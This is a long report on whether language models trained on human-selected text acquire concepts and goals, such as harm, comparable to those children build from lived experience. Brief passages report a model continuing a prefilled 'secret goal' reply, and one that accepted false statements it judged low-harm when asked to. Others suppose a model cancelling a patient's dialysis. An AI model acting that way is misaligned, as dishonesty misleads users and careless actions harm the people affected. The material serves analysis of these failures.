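# Learning from Human-Selected Text Instead of Lived Experience: Effects on the Concepts and Goals of AI Systems

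## Two ways of learning, and what would count as a difference

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from text such as books, web pages, forum arguments and computer code. Children first learn what a person is, what hurts and what somebody is trying to do by looking, grabbing and falling over, among adults who scold them, comfort them and talk to them for months before they can answer. In this report, "curated text" means the model's input, which was selected first by the people who chose what to write down and then by the developers who chose what to train on. "Lived experience" means the child's input, which consists of perceiving, acting, feeling and getting a response.

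Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much it matters that AI systems learn from text instead of lived experience. Some think a concept learned from text leaves out much of the human one, while others think a model can learn much the same concept without the experience. The question matters for AI safety because developers want AI systems to respect human values, and a system with a faulty concept of harm could cause harm even while aiming to avoid it.

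### Harm, learned two ways

An eighteen-month-old girl wants her brother's toy truck and bites his arm. He screams. Her mother says "no", pulls her away and tells her that biting hurts him. A week later the brother bites her. Each time, pain or a crying face comes with a word and a restraining hand, all within seconds and about the same event.

In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) counted how often mothers in 26 American families intervened over misbehaviour, during visits of two and a half hours when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. Mothers intervened about ten times an hour, but only 6.4% of these episodes, or roughly two every three hours, involved hurting someone. In those episodes, 90% of the mothers' commands were blunt ("Don't hit your brother"), compared with 76% when the child was endangering herself and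 73% when she was making a mess. When mothers gave a reason for stopping a child from hurting someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time. The severity of the harm cannot explain why mothers responded differently to these episodes, since coders rated the dangers children posed to themselves as more serious, on average, than the harm they did to others.

Dahl's explanation is that toddlers feel pain when they fall off a couch but not when they hit someone, so they depend on other people's signals to learn that hitting is wrong. The observations fit this explanation but don't prove it. They come from mostly college-educated homes around one Californian university, and they record the signals children receive much better than how children interpret them. Still, they complicate the idea that children learn about harm through their own bodily experience, because much of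 what toddlers learn about hurting others comes from other people, some of it in words.

A language model meets harm in accident reports, court judgments, novels, first-aid pages, threats and jokes. This gives it far more language to learn from than any child has, and covers a wider range of harms than a young child encounters, including slow poisoning and pension fraud. But at this stage the model has no body, and no one responds to it. Frank (2023) points out in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that training text is stripped of its context and gives the model no chance to intervene, whereas children hear much of their language in exchanges they take part in. Frank adds that evolution may equip infants with ideas about objects and agents before they learn anything. So if a child's concept of harm turns out richer than a model's, the child's experience and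 the child's brain are both possible causes, and comparing adults with fully trained models cannot separate them.

### From predicting text to an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a huge collection of text, using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for the prediction at position *t* is −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant one.

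Next-word prediction penalises a model for ignoring what people want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda, not knowing that David wants the same job, asks him for a reference, and he writes her a lukewarm one. A model that tracks only which words tend to appear near "reference" might expect "glowing" and give "lukewarm" a probability of 2%. A model that represents David's ambition, and Linda's ignorance of it, might give "lukewarm" 30%. These percentages are invented, but with them the first model incurs a penalty of 3.9 and the second a penalty of 1.2. Over billions of sentences, training favours internal machinery that lowers the penalty, and for text about people that often means machinery that tracks what each person wants and knows.

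Better prediction of a story often, though not always, comes from representing what its characters know. In the original story, the phrase "what she didn't know" comes just before the news about David and by itself makes a betrayal more likely. A model that had learned only that cue would get part of the same improvement in prediction. Learning to predict text creates pressure to represent minds, but it does not establish how far any given model has come to do so.

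After pretraining, a model continues documents, and it can continue a story in the voice of almost anyone. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call the characters it can simulate personas. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which human raters or automatic checks score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pretraining, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is.

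### The two selections

Writers leave out what their readers already know, which researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats the standard example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. The bias also affects how often different harms are mentioned. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. Small everyday injuries, like those toddlers get every week, are presumably even more underreported.

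The damage this does to what a model learns is less clear than the examples suggest. Earlier studies found that language models overestimated rare events, and many researchers expected larger models to make the problem worse. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested models on the typical colours of things and found that two of the largest text models of the day, PaLM-540B and a version of GPT-3, had started to overcome the bias. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) notes that texts omit the obvious, but cites several studies in which models still learned a good deal of perceptual knowledge from text. One reason may be that writers presuppose what they do not state. Hardly anyone writes that people breathe, but many writers imply it by saying that someone held her breath. The first selection therefore distorts how often a fact appears, but a model can still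 learn some facts that are rare in text.

Developers make the second selection. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text behind that model as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company trained and tested the two models, mentions removing duplicates and sorting data by classification. Some of this work is routine cleaning, but some is meant to affect how the model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the make-up of the pretraining data among the things the company improved to make the model better aligned, that is, more likely to behave as its developers intend. Developers also add text that no person wrote. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training material with other models, including three of its own earlier ones.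 The first selection affects that material indirectly, because the earlier models learned from human text.

Parents also select what their children experience. Baby gates and locked drawers prevent whole classes of accident, but as Dahl observes, parents can't make a sibling safe in the same way. They can prevent most falls but hardly any bites, whereas a developer can in principle remove a topic from the training text entirely.

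### Current models are not pure text learners

The contrast between a child who learns from the world and a model that learns only from text is a simplification. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than a billion images as well as text, but no audio or video. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Part of the audio and video was used only as transcripts, captions or other written descriptions, so the model received that part as text that somebody chose to write.

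Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the order of training in more detail than most developers' reports do. The company trained the core of its larger model on text alone for 27 of 30 trillion tokens, then added images, video and audio. For its smaller model, the stage that mixed text with other media made up 22 of 48 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning on coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks followed. At each step the model attempted 1,568 tasks sixteen times each, issuing commands and seeing the results, and graders scored the attempts. In this stage, unlike in pretraining, the model's actions have consequences. But those consequences are narrow. A program runs or crashes, or a grader prefers one solution to another, and nobody in the environment gets hurt.

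This limits what any single result can prove. When a current assistant handles a question about pain or intention well, images and practice may have contributed, so its success does not show that text was enough. Studies that isolate text mostly use older or smaller models, whose failures may come from their size rather than their lack of senses. Research on text-only learning therefore relies on several kinds of approximate evidence.

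### Shallow, or differently grounded

A concept here is an internal representation that a learner uses to sort cases, draw inferences and guide action. Grounding is whatever connects such a representation, or a word, to the thing it is about. For the toddler's "hurt", that includes pain and her brother's face. Philosophers have long disagreed about what grounds a model's "hurt", and whether relations among words can ground it at all. Experiments can make progress without resolving that dispute, because the two main suspicions about models lead to different predictions.

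The model's concept might be shallow, so that the model gives the usual verdict on familiar wordings but fails when surface details change or when the situation calls for action. It might instead be differently grounded, supporting much the same inferences as the human concept even though the model built it from other inputs.

| Test | Prediction for a shallow concept | Prediction for a differently grounded one |
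| --- | --- | --- |
| The same case in new words | Verdicts shift with the wording | Verdicts hold |
| A case unlike anything in the training text | Verdicts follow the nearest familiar phrase | Verdicts are mostly right, with errors where the case turns on an unfamiliar physical or bodily fact |
| The same case with that fact spelled out | Little improvement | Most of the errors disappear |
| A task in which nobody mentions harm | The model does not register the harm | The model registers the harm and can take it into account |

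Suppose a model condemns punching a stranger. To test it with new wording, an experimenter could describe an equally obvious injury in the flat style of a maintenance log. An unfamiliar case could involve a person who switches on a lamp near an invented animal whose skin blisters under lamplight. To test the model's actions, the experimenter could ask it to tidy a clinic's calendar in which deleting an apparent duplicate would cancel a patient's dialysis. A model could do well on some kinds of harm and badly on others, so the conclusion may differ between them.

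Keller and Eisenmann recount an episode that shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In a classic test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed such tests. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and in many such variations the model failed to recognise that the character's belief had changed. These failures suggest a shallow concept of belief, but in 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many errors of this type to the models' failure to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors went away when the researchers stated this explicitly, which is the pattern in the table's third row.

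The repair is evidence for different grounding, but it is not decisive. A sentence about what the character can see supplies the missing fact but also gives away part of the answer, so it might also help a model with a poor grasp of belief. A fairer test would supply the physical fact and leave the model to infer what the character believes. Frank adds that researchers need positive evidence that a model is not reciting test items from its training data, and that they need to give children and models matching versions of a task. Matching the tasks is difficult because most experiments with children rely on more than language.

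### Having a concept and having a goal

Understanding what people value is different from aiming at it. A crime novelist and a poisoner both need to understand harm, but they have different goals. In language models the gap between understanding and goals can be wide, because predicting text requires a grasp of every sort of character. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of rogue machines in writing about AI. They find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude any such goal. More likely, the model was predicting what a secretive AI in a text would say.

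A learned goal, by contrast, is an outcome or standard that a trained system's behaviour tends towards, rather than one it can only describe. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show that a model can have and use a concept without the matching goal prevailing. Anthropic found that when instructions asked for false statements, the model went along with claims it knew to be false more often than its recent predecessors did, if it judged that the claims would do little harm. The model could tell true from false and considered harm in deciding, but its commitment to honesty gave way.

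Value learning means getting an AI system to acquire human values from evidence about people, and to act on them. Curated text offers a great deal of evidence for acquiring values. Whether the system acts on them depends on what training does with that evidence, including reinforcement learning, which can instil habits nobody chose. For the girl who bit her brother, both parts came at the same time, because the scream, the reason and the prohibition all belonged to one event. A model mostly gets them in separate stages, first through descriptions of harm and later through training that puts pressure on its own conduct.

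When a model deletes the dialysis appointment, the fault may lie in its concept of harm or in its goals. Experimenters can begin to tell which by giving the same model the same calendar and asking whether anyone could get hurt. If it identifies no danger, its concept of harm failed. If it describes the danger correctly, its goals are more likely to be at fault, but the question may have prompted it to consider the patient for the first time.

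## Philosophical arguments on whether text alone can supply concepts

Some philosophers and linguists think it is a mistake to blame the cancelled dialysis appointment on the model's faulty concept of harm. In their view, a system that has processed only text doesn't mean anything by "harm", so it has no concept of harm that could be faulty. Their opponents think text can supply much of what people mean by their words, or can at least make a model's internal states be about the world.

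Most of the arguments rely on imagined cases. Another imagined case helps to compare them, that of a woman who has read everything ever written about pain but has never felt any. Although some people cannot feel pain, this woman is hypothetical, and the only question here is what each theory implies about her.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Classical AI programs stored words as arbitrary symbols and rearranged them according to explicit rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. Cryptologists can decipher dead languages because they already know another language and have knowledge of the world.

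Harnad argues that the program's symbols connect only to other symbols, and that connections among meaningless symbols cannot make any of them meaningful. He concludes that any meaning in the program's output comes from the people who read it. He proposes tying a basic stock of words to perception, through internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on the senses and through learned detectors for the features that separate, say, horses from donkeys. Other words can then be grounded by describing them with these basic words. For example, somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence.

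This helps the woman who has never felt pain, because the description "the feeling that makes people scream and snatch their hands off a stove" consists largely of words she has already tied to things she has seen. On Harnad's account, she could recognise people in pain and most of the events that cause it, and would lack only the feeling. A text-only model has no basic stock of words to build on, so on the same account it lacks even a partial concept of harm. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad still holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

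Unlike the programs Harnad first had in mind, language models are neural networks, which he thought might provide the link to perception. They represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training places words that people use in similar ways close together, so the vectors are not arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, nevertheless think his worry still applies, because a model can go endlessly from numbers to other numbers, just as the dictionary's reader can go endlessly from characters to other characters.

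But they reject Harnad's remedy, using a thought experiment of their own. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would link the word "fire" to the sight of flames and to the movement of pulling a hand away. Yet it would have received only recordings, much as a language model receives only text. If the trouble with language models is that they are cut off from the world, the network has the same trouble. Linking words to sensory representations doesn't explain what makes those representations about anything.

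This refutes the idea that adding senses is enough. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that senses help, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, restated the problem for language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one castaway's place. It can handle small talk, but then an angry bear chases the other castaway, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not give useful advice.

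Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two people and receives only the expressions. They argue that expressions alone do not reveal this relation, so the octopus cannot learn meaning however long it listens.

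The story combines a forecast about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and later models have undermined the forecast. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023, models often gave plausible answers even to another of the original examples, a request for instructions to build a coconut catapult. One reason is that language models are trained on far more text than the octopus overheard from two people, including survival guides and plenty of text about bears.

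The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction that the octopus will make a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, and many readers will still feel that the octopus means nothing by "coconut". But the retold version predicts no mistakes in conversation, only when the octopus has to match words to objects, for instance if somebody hands it several objects and asks for the coconut. In the retold version, the woman who has never felt pain could likewise correspond with a patient for years without being found out. The original version predicts that she would make a mistake as soon as a question depended on something about pain that nobody had written down, and an experimenter could check that.

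*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a formal version of the argument by Merrill and colleagues. A learner sees only text, including assertions, and has to reproduce the pattern of meanings behind it, roughly by working out which expressions have the same value. It can succeed if the language is transparent in a strong sense, with each expression keeping the same value in every context. If values can change with context, the task can become uncomputable, meaning no procedure is guaranteed to complete it. Ordinary language is full of expressions whose values change, such as "I'm hurt", which is about whoever says it. However, the result doesn't show how often a learner will go wrong on the sentences people actually write.

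### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning must come from reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. People understand "justice" although nobody can point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a barcode. It would be a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

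These examples support conceptual-role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, including the inferences the person draws to and from it. Piantadosi and Hill add that people's concepts shape what they write, so text contains clues to how those concepts relate. A learner that gets good at predicting text can recover many of these relations. To the extent that its internal states then relate to one another as human concepts do, they share the meanings of those concepts. Reference is one part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others.

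Learners sometimes recover things that are missing from their data, which makes it more plausible that a system could get concepts from text. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, never saw a zinc ion in training, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where the ion belongs. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a result from physics, in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a single series of measurements. They suggest that text is a similar low-dimensional trace of thought. The comparison also implies a limit, because a series of measurements reveals only what affects it. If some aspect of pain made no difference to anything people wrote, no amount of text would reveal it.

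Conceptual-role semantics suits "harm" rather well. A burned hand, a ruined reputation and a stolen pension do not look or feel alike, but they play a similar role in people's reasoning. In each case somebody is worse off, and somebody may owe an apology or compensation. Such abstract words are also common. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, quotes an estimate that a five-word utterance has a 95% chance of including a word at least as abstract as "freedom". The theory implies that the woman who has only read about pain has nearly the whole concept of harm and a good part of the concept of pain. This is more believable given that people born blind make many colour judgements similar to those of sighted people.

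One objection is that the theory works better for words like "and" than for words like "harm". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that it applies most naturally to logical words. Anyone who accepts "A and B" whenever they accept A and B separately, and who infers both A and B from "A and B", has arguably mastered "and" completely. "Harm" has a network of inferences too, but it also applies to particular events in the world, and the inferences do not obviously determine which ones.

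Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that shared structure is not enough for reference, using a style of argument that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928. Suppose a model's internal states stand in some relation R, such as being close together. Each state a can be paired with a different object in the world, f(a), in any way at all. We can then define a relation S that holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. By definition, the objects then have the same structure as the states. Ten states and ten objects can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and structure alone gives no reason to prefer a pairing that matches "hurt" with injuries over one that matches it with cheeses.

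A defender can require S to be a real relation, such as similarity in colour, not one invented for the purpose. That rules out nearly all the pairings, but sometimes more than one remains. In practice, a little outside help may then be enough to identify the right one. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script that nobody can read, and a very short key. The encyclopaedia is useless alone and the key contains little information, but together they give a reader a description of the world.

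Patel and Pavlick found something similar when they showed GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical colour codes. The model then gave good codes for other colour words. The codes are also text, so this tested how the model's colour words relate to one another more than it tested contact with colour. Photographs can help a model connect words for visible injuries to how those injuries look, but it is harder to say what would help it connect words to how an injury feels.

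### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that reference matters but disagree with him about what it requires. Their four-step argument draws on mainstream theories of how brain states come to represent things.

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying the information was useful.
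2. Writers perceive the world and act in it, so text carries information about the world, and so do states that a model learns from text.
3. Some training preserves states because they carry such information. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy is the clearest case, since whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
4. Therefore some internal states of a text-trained model refer to things in the world.

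The first step includes usefulness because carrying information is common and isn't enough for representation. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but doesn't represent it. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because they do this. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is in view. On this theory, anything that can represent the world must also be able to misrepresent it.

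The second step has a good precedent in ordinary life. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to uranium because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such chains. The precedent is imperfect because a person who has only heard of uranium has handled other metals, while a text-only model depends on other people's reports for everything. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference from the biological case. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

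The third step raises a difficulty for the concept of "harm". In pretraining, a model succeeds if it predicts the right token, regardless of what the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone can still be enough in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces helps a model predict legal moves. For most subjects, they rely on the part of post-training in which human raters score answers by standards that include harmlessness.

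So training preserves the internal states that carry information about scores. Answers that raters score as harmful usually are harmful. But if the raters do not know that two common medicines are dangerous together, a state that tracks what raters call harmful will do better in training than one that tracks harm. By the theory's test, the surviving state may then refer to rated harm rather than harm itself.

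Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully alien, tracking features that matter for prediction or reward but don't divide up the world as people do. They also hold that a state can refer to something while being systematically inaccurate about it. If their argument works, it shows that a model's states can be about the world, but not that the state behind the word "harm" is about harm, or that what the model has learned about harm is correct. On this theory, the woman who has only read about pain refers to pain just as she refers to uranium. Her beliefs about pain can therefore be false, but the theory provides no estimate of how many are.

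### Relations without contents

Xie and Alanwar offer a compromise by treating language as a codebook, a lookup table that a community shares and maintains. A word is an index into the table. The word "car" is only a few bytes long, but it can make a listener picture a box on four wheels because the listener already has that picture. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn from it which concepts are similar and how they combine. The contents of the entries come from the senses, so a model without sensors has to infer each entry's content from the entries around it.

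This implies that the woman who has only read about pain has uneven knowledge of it. She knows that a scald resembles a burn, that toothache throbs and that most people would prefer an itch to a burn or a toothache. She can only guess how each of these feels from how it relates to similar sensations, and her guess is good where those relations leave few possibilities and poor elsewhere. Xie and Alanwar draw a comparison with people born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look is close to sighted people's on most dimensions but differs on colour. A model's concept of harm should be uneven in the same way, reliable about which acts are worse than others but less reliable where the answer depends on what an injury feels like.

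This position gives experimenters the most to work with, but its central distinction is less clear than it sounds. A supporter of conceptual-role semantics would deny that any content remains once all the relations are in place. The content of a concept also varies between people. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. If sharing a concept required identical content, those people would not share the concept of a penguin. The gap between the woman and somebody with toothache is presumably larger than the gap between two people with toothache, but it looks like a difference of degree, and a guess based on neighbouring concepts could be nearly right.

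How good such guesses are is an empirical question. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, considers whether researchers can learn anything from language models about how humans understand language. Critics had said no because the models lack symbolic structure and grounding. Pavlick replies that it is too early to rule the models out, because the answer depends on their internal representations and procedures, and recent findings undermine the usual assumptions about their symbolic structure and grounding. Piantadosi and Hill similarly think that nobody can tell from a system's architecture or training data which meanings it has.

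Pavlick's advice has a limit if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a state's reference depends partly on its history, which inspecting the state will not reveal. But a researcher can find out whether a model's concept of harm is shallow without first deciding what it refers to. She can look for an internal state that responds to injuries across many wordings, alter it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have used this method on models that learned board games from lists of moves, and found that the models encode board positions in ways that affect which moves they produce.

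### Passing on what others found out

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, thinks the question of what a model understands is badly posed. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, since prices and official categories also condense information from many people.

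According to this argument, children learn about causes by acting on the world and revising their beliefs when something unexpected happens, whereas pretraining makes a model better at reproducing patterns in what people have written. On this view, a model passes on discoveries without making them, and asking whether it understands harm is as misplaced as asking whether a library does.

Yiu and her co-authors tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but a teapot with a round base is more useful. Young children were good at choosing the useful object. The language models of the time were good at identifying which objects usually go together but worse at finding the substitute.

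The view that AI systems transmit knowledge without discovering any is persuasive as an account of pretraining, but it fits later training much less well. When Xiaomi's model issues commands and learns from the results, it is finding out what works, if only inside a computer. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to systems that have discovered new mathematical algorithms without a body or physical surroundings. Such systems are therefore not limited to transmission.

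The account holds up better for harm, because nobody gets hurt in a coding environment. What a model knows about injury still comes from people who suffered it, saw it or treated it. The woman who has only read about pain is in a similar position. She knows every hazard that somebody has reported, but if a new office chair gives people backache, she will not find out by sitting in it. A model is likewise likely to be slow to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has yet described. The disadvantage is smaller for familiar kinds, since most adults also know about arsenic from other people, and Dahl's toddlers depended on their mothers to learn that biting hurts.

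### Meaning harm and acting on it

Suppose Harnad is right and a text-only model means nothing by "harm". It can still manage a clinic's calendar, and a patient's dialysis can depend on how well it does so. If the model keeps her appointment reliably, and for reasons that will hold up in new situations, she is safe whether or not its internal states mean anything. A model that did mean something by "harm" could still harm her, since knowing what "pain" means doesn't stop torturers from inflicting it.

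The two questions overlap in many versions of conceptual-role semantics, which count guiding action, along with reasoning, as part of a concept's role. People who believe that something will hurt usually try to avoid it, and most try to spare others too. If that tendency is part of the concept, someone who draws every correct inference about pain but is unmoved by it has only part of the concept. A model fresh from pretraining would then have an incomplete concept of harm for a reason unrelated to senses. It can predict a poisoner's next move as well as a nurse's, and doing so requires no fixed tendency to prevent harm.

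Ma and Narayanan make a related argument about motivation. To pursue a goal, a system has to rank some situations above others. They argue that a purely predictive system learns how symbols go together but has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. A body or human feedback could supply it.

This argument overlooks that a good predictor of text about people has to represent how people rank situations. But pretraining does not give the system a ranking that governs its own behaviour. Human feedback can supply one without the system ever being hurt or seeing anyone hurt. That ranking is the raters' own, however, so it misses any harms they failed to notice.

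Having felt pain does not guarantee that someone will act well on it, either. A nurse who vividly remembers her own burns may be in a hurry and forget to give a patient morphine before changing a dressing, while a colleague who has never felt pain can read in the patient's notes that the change will be agonising and give the morphine in time.

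## What children and language models take in

People who stress lived experience often argue that because children manage with far less language than models do, something other than language must be helping them. Researchers have fairly good estimates for some of the amounts that children and models take in, but they know others only to within a factor of a thousand or more.

### Counting words

Frank estimates that a child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Where people talk less, the figure is closer to 100,000 a month, or 6 million by five. Books add to the total later, and a 20-year-old who reads two or three a week may have taken in 400 million words.

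Language models take in far more words than children do. Frank put the gap at up to a factor of 100,000, using models trained on between 500 billion and 3.6 trillion tokens. Training collections have grown since. In his lecture slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2025) assumes 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, which is as many as Xiaomi used for its larger model. A model trained on that much text reads about 330,000 words for every word that a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard, and more than 3 million for every word that a five-year-old in a quiet home has heard. It reads 50,000 words for every word that the bookish 20-year-old has taken in.

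A model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and chemistry from its training text, so these ratios don't show that it needs so many words to learn what a five-year-old knows. Experiments test that need more directly by training models on the amount of language a child takes in.

The figures for children come from sampling and extrapolation. In a common method, a child wears a small recorder on the chest for 8 to 16 hours while the family goes about its day. Software then sorts the sound into the child's own voice, other children, women and men. Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) report in *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* that some families leave the recorder on a table or in a drawer, and that the software can mistake a television for somebody in the room. They cite a review of 33 accuracy studies of LENA, the system most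 researchers use. On average, LENA correctly identified 64% of the speech from a given type of speaker, and 59% of its assignments were right. In individual studies, the share it correctly identified ranged from 11% to 80%.

Errors of this size matter a great deal when comparing families, but they hardly affect the comparison between children and models. Even if recorders missed half of all speech, a model would still be trained on about 165,000 words for each word the child in the talkative home heard.

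### Speech addressed to somebody else

Children differ even more in how much of the speech around them is child-directed, meaning addressed to them rather than overheard. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites a study in which toddlers in Chicago received 605 child-directed utterances an hour and toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village received 55.

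Children in several small-scale societies hear similarly little speech directed at them. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, recorded 12 children in Shipibo-Konibo villages in the Peruvian Amazon. Each hour, the children heard 3.9 minutes of directed speech and 16.3 minutes of other people's conversation. An earlier study found 3.6 minutes of directed speech and 21 minutes of overheard speech for Tseltal Maya children in southern Mexico. On Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, the figures were 3.1 and 36 minutes. Schick and Stoll warn against comparing these figures closely, because they depend heavily on what researchers count as input. But all three groups heard well under an hour a day of speech meant for them, and children in such communities still learn to talk.

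Foushee and Srinivasan tested whether Tseltal infants learn words by overhearing. Tseltal mothers carry their babies in a sling for most of the day and rarely speak to them. In the study, a baby between 5 and 15 months old sat on its mother's lap, facing two screens that showed different pictures. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, such as "look at the sheep", while a camera recorded where the baby looked. On average, the 21 babies spent about 12 percentage points more of their looking time on a picture when the mother named it than when she named the other one. American babies of similar ages have scored similarly.

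The babies might have learned those nouns during the few minutes an hour when people speak to them directly, so the researchers also tested greetings. Tseltal adults greet each other with terms that depend on sex and age. There is no term for greeting a baby, so a baby who knows any of these greetings must have overheard it. Babies tended to look at the right face, but the evidence is weaker than for the nouns. In the analysis that compared matched pairs of trials, 11 of 15 babies scored above zero, which could be chance. An analysis that included more trials found a clear effect.

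Children may still learn less from overheard speech than from speech addressed to them. Schick and Stoll found that, at every age from one to four, speech directed at a child predicted which words the child used most better than surrounding talk did. Surrounding talk mattered little before the age of two. However, they compared words from the same recording sessions, and people talking with a child tend to repeat the child's words. Some of the advantage of directed speech may therefore reflect this repetition rather than learning.

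A language model in pretraining resembles the Tseltal baby in the sling, since almost everything it reads was written for somebody else. The Tseltal results make it harder to argue that learners must be spoken to in order to learn what words mean. But the baby can also see who is greeting whom, while the model gets only what writers thought worth describing.

### Counting bytes

LeCun thinks that word counts make children's data look far too small, because most of what children learn from is not language. His slides estimate how much information reaches a child through the eyes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second:

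57,600,000 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Yann LeCun estimates that a large language model is trained on 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, based on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. He concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than the model.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on a very rough estimate for the optic nerve. In an earlier set of slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a smaller text collection, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model. Eighteen months later, he cut the rate per fibre from ten bytes a second to one and raised the amount of text by a factor of 4.5, which left the child with only about a quarter more data than the model. Under his current assumptions, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have seen more data than the child.

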